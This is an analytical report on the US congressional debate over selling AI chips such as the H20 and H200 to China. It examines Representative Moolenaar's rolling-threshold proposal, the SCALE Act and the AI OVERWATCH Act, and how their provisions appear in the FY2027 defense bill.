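The House Select Committee on China considers selling weaker AI chips to China dangerous mainly because China is short of computing power. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, argues that even a chip that looks poor by American standards lets Chinese developers do more, and that the PLA can use what they build.

The House set up the committee in 2023 to investigate competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It can hold hearings, obtain documents and recommend laws, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. For export controls, that job belongs mainly to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. For example, Foreign Affairs passed the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, a week after the Select Committee recommended it in a report, according to the Select Committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control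 Legislation*.

Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, was the only member who signed its main letters to the Commerce Department about AI chips in 2025. The letters set out his position, which not every member shares.

### DeepSeek's 60,000 chips

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, called the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security." Moolenaar released it in April 2025 with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's top Democrat. One of its four main findings was that DeepSeek's model appeared to run on Nvidia chips and reportedly used tens of thousands that the United States restricted. The other three concerned the flow of Americans' data to China, censorship, and the copying of American models through distillation.

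The report's summary hardly mentions military use. The only direct link it draws to China's military is that DeepSeek sent user data through infrastructure connected to a company on a US government list of Chinese military companies. Most of the evidence that PLA units were ordering tools based on DeepSeek's models was published after the report.

The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) says DeepSeek reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and may have evaded export controls to get them. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee took that number from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* was more cautious, saying "we believe" DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and warning that these were a mixture of H100s and the weaker H800s and H20s. The other 10,000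 chips in the committee's figure were probably older A100s.

This total cannot show how many chips DeepSeek got illegally, because Nvidia could sell Chinese companies A100s freely until late August 2022, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, a week before the report came out. All these chips were "currently restricted," as the committee said, but DeepSeek could have bought most of them while the sales were legal. To find out more, the committee asked Nvidia about its customers in 11 Asian countries.

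The committee also accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of ordering a modified chip "specifically to exploit regulatory loopholes" after the October 2023 rule. Nvidia did design the H20 to fit under that rule's limits. Whether this was exploitation or compliance depends on whether the limits covered everything the government wanted to prevent.

### Comparing the H20 with what China can make

When the Trump administration decided to let H20 sales resume, Moolenaar objected within days. Reuters' *Top Republican on China panel objects* (2025) described his July 18 letter as an unusual public disagreement with the administration by a fellow Republican.

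In the letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar argued that officials should compare the H20 with chips that China can make in useful numbers, because the controls exist to keep the PLA from developing advanced AI. Much of the debate that week was about how far the H20 trailed Nvidia's best chips, which he called "the wrong comparison." He concluded that Commerce should set a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above the current Chinese level.

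Moolenaar's argument depended on the H20 being both better than Chinese chips and far more plentiful. If Huawei could have supplied as many chips as Nvidia, refusing to sell the H20 would only have sent customers to Huawei. He cited an estimate by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American AI companies would deploy more than 14 million.

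Neither number is reliable. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips. Moolenaar's footnote for the 14 million cites a think-tank paper on the "AI Diffusion Framework" and dates it July 2024, six months before the Biden administration issued that framework, so at least part of the citation is wrong. But even 800,000 chips would be less than 6% of 14 million. Huawei still cannot meet Chinese demand, but its 950DT now has better specifications than the H20, so the point about quantity has held up better than the point about quality.

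In his letter, Moolenaar asked Commerce how much the PLA's AI could improve if buyers diverted H20s to the Chinese military. That is the right question for judging the military risk, but he did not try to answer it. Nvidia did not address it either. A company spokesperson replied that the government had "made the best decision for America" and that America wins when the world builds on its technology.

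### The rolling technical threshold

On August 25 Moolenaar sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a more detailed proposal, which the House Select Committee on the CCP also published. He wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to allow chips no more than marginally better than the best one China made "at a commercially relevant scale." This rolling technical threshold would replace the practice of defining a safe chip by how far it trailed the best American chips, the approach behind selling China "our fourth best chip." BIS would reset the threshold from a yearly intelligence assessment, using four measures: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

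Moolenaar argued that a limit on each chip would not be enough, because China could buy huge numbers of permitted chips. He called this "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." To prevent it, he proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. The cap would count both the chips China makes and those it imports, so every chip Huawei made would reduce what American companies could sell.

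The letter applied the same threshold to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Moolenaar preferred renting in some ways, since a cloud company can check its customers, log each job, and shut out military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. It can also cut off a customer later, which Nvidia cannot do once it has sold a chip.

According to Epoch AI, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in May 2026, and the United States had about 14.4 million. China therefore had about 14% of the US total, well over the proposed cap. If BIS had adopted the cap and accepted those figures, it would have had to refuse every sale.

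### The objection to the H200

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again on December 12, 2025, four days after President Trump announced the H200 decision. In the letter, which is on the committee's website, he disputed the White House's reading of Huawei's CloudMatrix system and argued that a country's total computing power was the "single most decisive factor" in advanced AI. He said the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, and warned that selling China potentially millions of H200s would put that lead at risk.

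The letter's argument is about which country leads in AI. It never mentions the PLA or connects AI leadership to military power. Moolenaar made that connection in January 2026, when he wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia, DeepSeek and the PLA.

Moolenaar's best evidence about Huawei was a teardown of its 910C chip by the research firm TechInsights, which found Taiwanese and South Korean parts. After Washington acted against TSMC over the Taiwanese processors, he doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all." He was too pessimistic about Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, though with foreign memory.

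Other parts of the letter rest on weak sources. Moolenaar cited an article on AInvest, an investment news site, for the claim that Huawei's planned 910D was a step backward. He did not mention the 950 series, which Huawei had already announced. He also wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips, but his footnote cites a Reuters story in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements.

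### How the SCALE Act would work

Moolenaar introduced his threshold as a bill on April 15, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, sets out a procedure that the Commerce Department would repeat at least once a year:

1. Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of the AI chips made by China and other adversaries. These must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth and something the bill calls "memory capacity bandwidth."
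2. They estimate how many AI chips the adversaries make, import and rent, and how many their companies want.
3. Commerce picks the most capable Chinese-designed chip that factories in China produce in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of that demand. Prototypes and small batches don't count.
4. Commerce denies a license for any chip that performs better than 110% of this benchmark. If no Chinese chip meets the 25% test, it denies all applications.
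5. For a chip under the limit, Commerce still presumes denial if the sale would take the adversaries' total above 5% of the AI hardware in the United States.

The SCALE Act halves the 10% cap in the August letter. It also repeats several conditions from the January 2026 rule, including the laboratory tests and the cap tied to American sales. Commerce could still refuse a sale even if the chip met every condition. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would base controls on "objective metrics" and give American business a level playing field.

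Suppose Huawei's Ascend 910C meets the 25% test and becomes the benchmark. The limits would be:

- TPP: 12,500 × 1.1 = 13,750
- Memory bandwidth: 3,200 × 1.1 = 3,520 GB per second
- Interconnect bandwidth: 784 × 1.1 = 862 GB per second

The newer Ascend 950DT would give limits of 8,800, 4,400 and 2,200. If a chip has to stay under every limit, which seems to be what the bill intends, the two benchmarks give these results:

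| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the 910C limits? | Under the 950DT limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | No: memory and interconnect | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | No: TPP and interconnect | No: TPP |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | No: all three | No: TPP and memory |

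The H20 passes if the benchmark is the 950DT but fails if it is the 910C, because it then exceeds the memory limit by 14%, despite having only 17% of the permitted TPP. The features that make it fail also make it good at inference. The bill requires Commerce to use the "most capable" Chinese chip as the benchmark but doesn't specify how to rank two chips when each is better at something.

The bill's wording on memory is also unclear. It could mean capacity, bandwidth or both, whereas Moolenaar's explanation of the bill refers to "memory capacity," the amount a chip can hold. If only capacity counted, the H20's 96 GB would be well under a limit of 141 GB, although its links would still be too fast.

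However, the bill might not apply to the H20. The bill defines AI hardware as products in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the Commerce Control List, plus anything the commerce secretary adds. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of 3A090, and the government restricted it in 2025 through a separate notice to the company. The bill would therefore cover the H20 only if the secretary added it, even though that chip prompted Moolenaar to propose a moving benchmark.

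### Does any Chinese chip count?

Huawei's output is probably too low for any of its chips to become the benchmark. A chip made in a given quantity meets the 25% test only if total demand is no more than four times that quantity:

- Ascend 910C: 430,000 × 4 = 1.72 million chips
- Ascend 950PR: 750,000 × 4 = 3 million chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. If those orders were all genuine and came on top of domestic purchases, demand would be at least 3.5 million chips, and neither Huawei chip would count. If companies inflated their orders and real demand was between 2 and 3 million, only the 950PR would count. That chip reads its memory at 1.4 terabytes per second, so the limit would be about 1.5 terabytes per second, which even the A100 from 2020 exceeds.

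The bill also limits the count to chips "physically fabricated" in China, so Commerce would have to exclude every 910C with a TSMC processor. It is less clear whether Commerce should count a 910C with a Chinese processor and South Korean memory. If foreign memory disqualifies a chip, only about 240,000 950DTs remain for 2026, or 7% of the demand of 3.5 million.

On these figures, Commerce would have to deny every application for the chips the bill covers, including the A100. The rolling threshold would start as a ban and loosen only when Chinese factories improved. Tightening it again would be hard, because Commerce could not lower the limit without citing a specific security threat. The bill does not specify what happens if a Chinese chip qualifies one year but not the next, for instance because Huawei runs out of stockpiled memory.

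The 5% cap leads to the same result. Five percent of 14.4 million H100e is 720,000, and China already has nearly three times that. Even if China added nothing, the United States would need about 40 million H100e before the cap allowed any sales. A court would have to read the bill very literally to accept an exporter's argument that no single sale would "cause" China to pass a limit it has already passed. The bill also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which puts China even further over the cap.

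### Can China be both dependent and deprived?

Moolenaar wants to keep China dependent on American hardware while denying it advanced AI. The SCALE Act commits the United States to both goals. Its statement of policy includes holding back adversaries' chipmakers by "crowding out their domestic markets" with American hardware. It also includes keeping any adversary's total AI computing power from approaching America's.

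American companies cannot crowd out Huawei for now under the bill's 5% cap. Huawei is expected to produce about 880,000 H100e of computing power in 2026. American companies would have to sell roughly as much to take that business away, but the cap allows China only 720,000 H100e in total, including everything it already owns.

The 10% cap in the August letter might allow limited exports as American data centers grow. If the United States took 78% of Nvidia's expected 2026 production, the American stock would rise to about 32 million H100e, and the cap to 3.2 million. China's existing stock and another year of Huawei chips would use up 2.9 million of that. This would leave about 300,000 H100e for American exporters, before counting any smuggled chips.

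A supporter of the bill could answer that dependence does not require large sales. Developers who train on even a small number of Nvidia chips write their software for Nvidia's platform, and may hesitate to leave it. Beijing's decision in July 2026 to let some companies buy H200s is consistent with this. But those companies wanted the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Customers depend on a chip because they cannot do the same job as well without it, so the sales that create the most dependence also add the most to what China can do.

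The 110% limit avoids much of this problem by permitting only a small improvement, but that also means it creates little dependence. Beijing has been holding back purchases of the H200, which is considerably better than anything Huawei sells. It seems unlikely to welcome a chip only 10% better than Huawei's, whatever Chinese companies would prefer. The threshold makes more sense as a way to deny China capability while losing as few harmless sales as possible. It does this better than a fixed limit because American companies would not have to give up sales that Huawei could easily make instead.

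### Depending on estimates of Huawei

Under the SCALE Act, what American companies may sell to China would depend heavily on estimates of Chinese chip production, which have varied enormously. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected no more than 200,000 Huawei chips, while SemiAnalysis expected millions. A difference that large could decide whether American companies may sell a fairly good chip or none at all.

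The December 2025 decision on the H200 shows how an estimate can mislead. The White House reportedly forecast capacity for "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, several times the actual output Epoch AI later estimated. If Commerce had used that forecast under the SCALE Act, the 910C could easily have passed the 25% test. If it had instead relied on Moolenaar's doubts about whether China could make the chip at all, the result would have been a ban.

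People with a stake in the estimate would also try to influence it. An American exporter would want officials to rate Huawei's factories highly. Huawei might prefer to look weak, so that Washington kept better chips out of its home market. The August letter asked for an intelligence assessment of at least medium confidence, but the bill sets no such standard. Commerce would publish its measures and put anything it could not release in a classified annex for Congress, so outsiders might be unable to check the most important figures.

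### What the committee has documented

The committee's most valuable evidence comes from records and testimony that only Congress could easily obtain. Much of the rest comes from news reports and think tanks, and the committee sometimes states it in its letters with more confidence than the sources justify.

| Claim | Evidence the committee gives | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently (January 2026) | Nvidia's own records | The claim itself, but not how much the help mattered |
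| Foreign factories made the main parts of the 910C (December 2025) | TechInsights' teardown | Where those parts came from, not what Chinese factories can make now |
| Tencent "almost certainly" used an H20 cluster that met the definition of a supercomputer (July 2025) | The Institute for Progress's calculation | The claim only if Tencent used H20s for its main training run |
| H20s "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1 (July 2025) | The committee's own April report | That H20s may have helped |
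| DeepSeek adapted R1 for the PLA, and China could sell the result (August 2025) | None | Nothing |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had trained on H800s. H20s would have been useful for the reinforcement learning that followed and for serving R1 to users. IFP names both chips but does not say how much each contributed. The "directly enabled" claim may therefore be true, but it goes beyond the public evidence.

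The last claim in the table, which Moolenaar made in August 2025, is the most alarming. He wrote that the military capabilities China could sell now included a version of R1 that DeepSeek had tuned for the PLA on American chips. He warned, for example, that Iran could have AI-enabled drone swarms able to navigate, choose targets and conduct electronic warfare against American or Israeli forces.

The PLA has published requests for DeepSeek-based systems, including one to command unmanned vehicles, but these requests do not show that DeepSeek has made a special version for the PLA or that China has offered one to Iran. DeepSeek's R1 model is far too large to run on a drone, although it could help plan a mission from a server on the ground. Iran would not need to buy anything from China to use it that way, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model.

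A narrower version of the warning is more plausible. Chinese companies could train small navigation and targeting programs on American chips and sell them inside drones. But training them takes relatively few chips, and China probably has enough already, so a ban on further sales would do little to prevent it.

### The committee's Democrats

Democrats on the committee supported strict controls in 2025, but they put more emphasis on how the administration made its decisions. Ten days after Moolenaar's July letter, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on Foreign Affairs, wrote to Lutnick to condemn the use of chip controls as leverage in trade talks, after officials had publicly described advanced AI chips as a "negotiating chip" (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025).

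Their letter, published by the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2025), raised the possibility that the administration had misled Congress about its reasons, either when it restricted the H20 in April or when it changed course in July. If the H20 was a danger to national security in April, a deal on rare earths did not make it safe. This objection would still apply if Chinese chips improved, because it does not depend on how the H20 compares with Huawei's chips. Krishnamoorthi also co-sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have blocked the H200 sales.

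The committee's leaders no longer agree about older chips. Ro Khanna of California replaced Krishnamoorthi as its top Democrat in early 2026. After his first hearing in that role in February, Khanna signaled that he was open to selling China chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but he did not endorse Trump's decision, Nellis reported for Reuters. As of June, AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) listed no cosponsors for Moolenaar's bill and no action since its introduction.

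### The Nvidia inquiry

In November 2026 the committee turned to Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, the customer that prosecutors were examining over chip smuggling. Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, agreed to interviews with the Select Committee and the House committees on foreign affairs and intelligence, according to the committee's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

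In a television interview excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar asked what confidential information the former Megaspeed executive close to Huang might have obtained, and whether she had influenced Nvidia's views on export controls and, through Nvidia, American policy. He also asked why the Commerce Department had not updated its Entity List for a year. He said Megaspeed had acquired more than $12 billion worth of advanced chips.

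Huang denied the main suspicions in nearly 12 hours of testimony on December 1. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he said the idea that the executive was a Chinese agent had "never crossed my mind." He also said she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter controls or to seek permission for H200 or Blackwell sales. Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a month before the H200 decision, but Huang said the two were unrelated. He said Nvidia had found no evidence of smuggling when it visited Megaspeed's sites, though he conceded that chips pass through "too many points of leakages" on their way to a data center.

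Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" when they released the transcript of his interview. In the excerpts they chose for the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he knew nothing about China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, or about the laws that compel Chinese citizens to cooperate with the state. He also agreed that smuggling needs to be fought and that advanced chips need strong licensing rules.

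The inquiry has so far revealed little about whether licensed H200s help the PLA. It is relevant to those sales mainly because BIS relies on exporters to vet their customers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Huang said Teter was ultimately responsible for Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and Teter had not heard of the Ministry of State Security either. Other employees may do the vetting and know much more. Moolenaar also said the two men's accounts differed on the Chinese military's use of Nvidia's chips, but his statement did not give details.

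Both interviews strengthened Moolenaar's demand for a law by the end of the year. In November he had said the "key question" was "what type of chips," and had called only Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin, "crown jewels." The Trump administration already barred sales of both to China, so a law covering only those chips would not stop sales of the H200.

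## What limits has Congress tried to write into law?

Congress's main bill on chip sales to China is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its first version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving a license and to certify that the buyer would not help China's military. Later versions would also ban sales of the most powerful chips. As of December 9, 2026, a version was part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which was awaiting votes in both chambers.

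### Which chips the act covers

Brian Mast introduced H.R. 6875, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), ten days after President Trump announced the H200 decision. It covers data-center chips in entries 3A090 and 4A090, plus any that reach one of these limits:

- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 3.2
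- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined

The H200 is far over the first limit, with a TPP of 15,832. The H20 stays under the first three, which match the outer limits of the 2023 rule that Nvidia designed the chip to fit. But its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bill's limit. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, the memory limits clearly cover the H20, though Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, wrote only that they "may still capture" it.

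These limits are fixed numbers, unlike the moving benchmark in Moolenaar's SCALE Act. The memory limit is low enough that an American chip that only matched the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950PR, 1,400 gigabytes per second, would need the full review.

H.R. 6875 originally would have let Commerce license even Blackwell chips after giving notice. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 added a class of "restricted" chips that Commerce must always refuse to license. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, has the same two classes. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators.

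Under S. 4456, a chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS uses for case-by-case review. The H200 falls below it and needs only notice and certification, while the B200, at 36,000, is banned. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the ban starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip's density is high enough, so Nvidia could not sell China a new chip with even a third of the H200's TPP.

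The ban does not count memory speed, so Khawam's conclusion that companies could not design future chips around these rules holds for fast processors but not for fast memory. Nvidia could combine the H20's processor, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, with the B200's memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The resulting chip could write text for a single user about twice as fast as the H20, and the bill would not require Commerce to refuse it.

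### Reviewing chips like weapons

Mast borrowed the review procedure from arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major weapons sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can then block the sale with a joint resolution. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has stopped a sale.

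A joint resolution is hard to enact because a president who supports the sale can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. To count under H.R. 6875, a resolution must also be enacted within 30 days of the notice. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and a president who used all ten would leave Congress less than three weeks for the original votes and the override.

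H.R. 6875 made it easy to force a vote on a joint resolution against a sale. It applied the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales, which prevents a filibuster, and gave the resolutions priority in the House. S. 4456 does not provide for a joint resolution. In June 2026 Mast proposed adding the act to the House defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment restored the joint resolution but not the fast track, so party leaders could decline to schedule a vote and 41 senators could block one. Congress can already pass a law against a sale, so a joint resolution without a fast track adds almost nothing to its powers.

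The June amendment also doubles the notice period to 60 days for applications that reach Congress between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. It leaves the deadline for enacting a joint resolution to stop a sale at 30 days, so lawmakers could use the extra time only to ask questions.

Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. Khawam explains that the State Department first shares a proposed sale with the relevant committees in confidence, usually for 20 to 40 days. Staff can ask for classified briefings, and a committee's chair or top minority member can place a hold. The department generally waits to send the formal notice until it has resolved their concerns. This review is a custom that neither the 1976 act nor the chip bills require, so lawmakers would gain the same influence over chip sales only if Commerce chose to adopt it.

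Even so, Congress would learn much more from the notice than it does now. Two committees would receive each application, with the buyer's name, the number of chips and the license conditions, before Commerce approved it. Under the present system, Mast published the approvals for Tencent, Alibaba and others in November 2026, six months after the last approval. The June amendment allows a joint resolution to name the buyer and the quantity, so introducing one would make a disputed sale public even if the resolution had no chance of passing.

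### What Commerce would have to certify

The certifications could restrict sales more than the threat of a joint resolution. Under H.R. 6875, Commerce must certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" exist to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, "directly or indirectly." The January 2026 rule requires much less. An exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military user or purpose, but the rule does not exclude buyers that have helped the military in other ways.

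S. 4456 also requires that the US government have no information indicating such support. Commerce could hardly certify this for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies and account for nearly a third of the chips BIS approved.

The word "indirectly" could exclude many more buyers, because a developer that publishes its models, as DeepSeek does, cannot ensure that the PLA will not use them. Read strictly, the certification would close this route to the PLA, which current license conditions leave most open, but it would do so by barring chip sales to any Chinese company that publishes its models.

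Two other certifications would be difficult to make honestly. One is that a sale will not harm America's advantage over China in total computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 7.2 times as much as China. Delivering the 75,000 H200s approved for Alibaba would alone reduce that to 6.9 times.

The other condition, in H.R. 6875, is that parts such as high-bandwidth memory are plentiful enough to meet all American demand. Memory makers had already sold their entire output for 2026. S. 4456 softened this condition. Commerce would have to certify only that the sale would not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and parts for American customers.

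However, Commerce would be judging its own decision. Neither bill sets a penalty for a false or careless certificate, and if Commerce wanted a sale, it could decide that a drop from 7.2 to 6.9 was too small to count as harm. It would have to give Congress the analysis behind each certificate, which would at least make a weak one easier to challenge.

Both bills would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy on AI and chip exports. They set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could end the freeze within weeks by finishing it quickly, or prolong the freeze indefinitely if it opposed sales.

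The strategy would have to address some of the main disputes about these chips, including whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones, as supporters of sales assume. Officials would also have to estimate what China could do with AI using only its own chips and chipmaking tools. Mast's June amendment adds a yearly Pentagon report on how the PLA uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. There is little public evidence on either subject, so these studies could be valuable even if Congress never blocked a sale.

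### The fight over the bills

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. American Compass, a conservative think tank, called it "how America First policy looks." Supporters argue that companies and the executive branch should not settle such important sales in private, and the approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list support their argument.

Some supporters make stronger claims than the evidence allows. FDD Action's June 2026 coalition letter, which asked congressional leaders to put export controls in the defense bill, said that restricted chips had turned up in Chinese military systems, which the purchasing records do not establish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." China already has about two million H100-equivalents, so another shipment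 would not give it a wholly new capability the way a first nuclear weapon would. Khawam also points out that AI developers such as Anthropic compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

Opponents object that the act takes power from the president. When someone on social media described it as an attack on presidential authority, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied, "Correct." Khawam considers the constitutional objection weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority over these exports comes from laws that Congress passed. In a defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress moved control of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it worried about technology reaching China. A joint resolution also goes to the president for signature, which avoids the constitutional problem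 of letting Congress overrule the executive on its own.

The commercial objection is that notice to Congress and possible votes there would make American suppliers slower and less reliable. A customer who has to wait another month, and may then lose the order, has more reason to buy from Huawei. But for the H200, the extra month would be a small part of the delay, because Beijing has held up imports for much longer. The certifications and the ban on new chips would cost Nvidia far more than the extra month would.

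A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the act in similarly worded posts over two days. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI." Some falsely claimed that the act would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China. The act would only give Congress a way to block them. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but did not identify who paid for this one. Mast blamed Jensen Huang and his "paid minions." Huang had publicly opposed the act, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

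Nvidia's influence over an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, is better documented. The bill would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of that year's defense package, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia led a lobbying effort with White House support, according to The Business Times. The January 2026 rule kept the bill's main idea by requiring exporters to show that sales to China will not leave American customers short. The bill might not have stopped many H200 sales, because Nvidia already had a large stock that few customers elsewhere wanted.

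*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or weaken the new chip provisions. Warren warned that corporate profits could override national security. She and other Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when they met that month, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, Tiahrt called for a defense bill without provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

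### The version in the defense bill

Supporters of chip controls used the defense bill because Congress passes one every year, but that year's bill faced unusual difficulty. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. These votes are therefore a poor measure of support for chip controls.

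The chip provisions gained support after Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive became public. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that a proposed package of changes to the Senate bill included a ban on very powerful chips and a way to verify whether chips had been diverted. In early December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the three export-control bills into the defense bill.

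The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times described the ban as lasting at least 18 months. The bill's text is dated December 8. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up the next day, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

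| Version | Blackwell chips | H200 | H20 | Joint resolution to block a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875, December 2025 | Notice and certification | Notice and certification | Notice and certification | Yes, with a fast track |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | Banned | Notice and certification | Notice and certification | No |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Banned | Notice and certification | Notice and certification | Yes, without a fast track |
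| Defense bill, December 2026 | Banned for at least 18 months | Apparently still open to licensing | Depends on whether the memory limits remain | Unclear |

The version that Banks put into the Senate's bill in July is the clearest guide to how the defense bill might treat the H200. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described it as writing the January rule's current controls into law. Before licensing "less advanced" chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access.

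If the December text keeps the July wording, it will do much less about military use than S. 4456. The July wording would make Commerce confirm to Congress that exporters were following the current rules, which do not cover what happened with DeepSeek. In 2023 Commerce could have certified that a sale to DeepSeek broke no existing rule, because the company was on no blacklist, but it could not have honestly certified that DeepSeek would never help the PLA, even indirectly.

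The administration already refuses to allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would not change what Nvidia can sell now. It would stop the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H20 within about three months. That has some value, particularly if Nvidia still wants to sell China a chip like the B30A. The ban is also easier for the White House to accept because it matches current policy. Banks presented the act as reinforcing Trump's own policy, even though Sacks had opposed the earlier version.

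If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in June 2028. By then, at the recent rate of progress, Nvidia's best chip should be about twice as fast as today's. Blackwell will be an older generation, as the H200 was when Trump approved it, and the administration could make the same argument for selling Blackwell. S. 4456 has no end date for its ban and would prevent Commerce from changing the limits until two years after Congress received the strategy, a wait that Khawam noted would take up most of Trump's remaining term.

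The reported text would also allow much of what Nvidia's Huang has asked for. According to Techkoll, he said China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. Chris McGuire has argued that the only sensible policy is to stop all AI chip exports to China. He wrote of the January rule that no policy could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security." Reporting on the defense bill does not suggest that Congress has accepted his argument for chips as old as the H200.

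### Tracking, renting and chipmaking tools

The defense bill also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their chips to help prevent smuggling. Its location checks would reveal little about how Chinese companies use chips they bought legally.

McGuire told Reuters that the bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to rented chips. BIS already imposed this requirement for large data centers in November, but it could withdraw its own rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The bill's effect on the PLA would depend on its threshold, since the November rule's threshold is far too high to cover a typical military rental.

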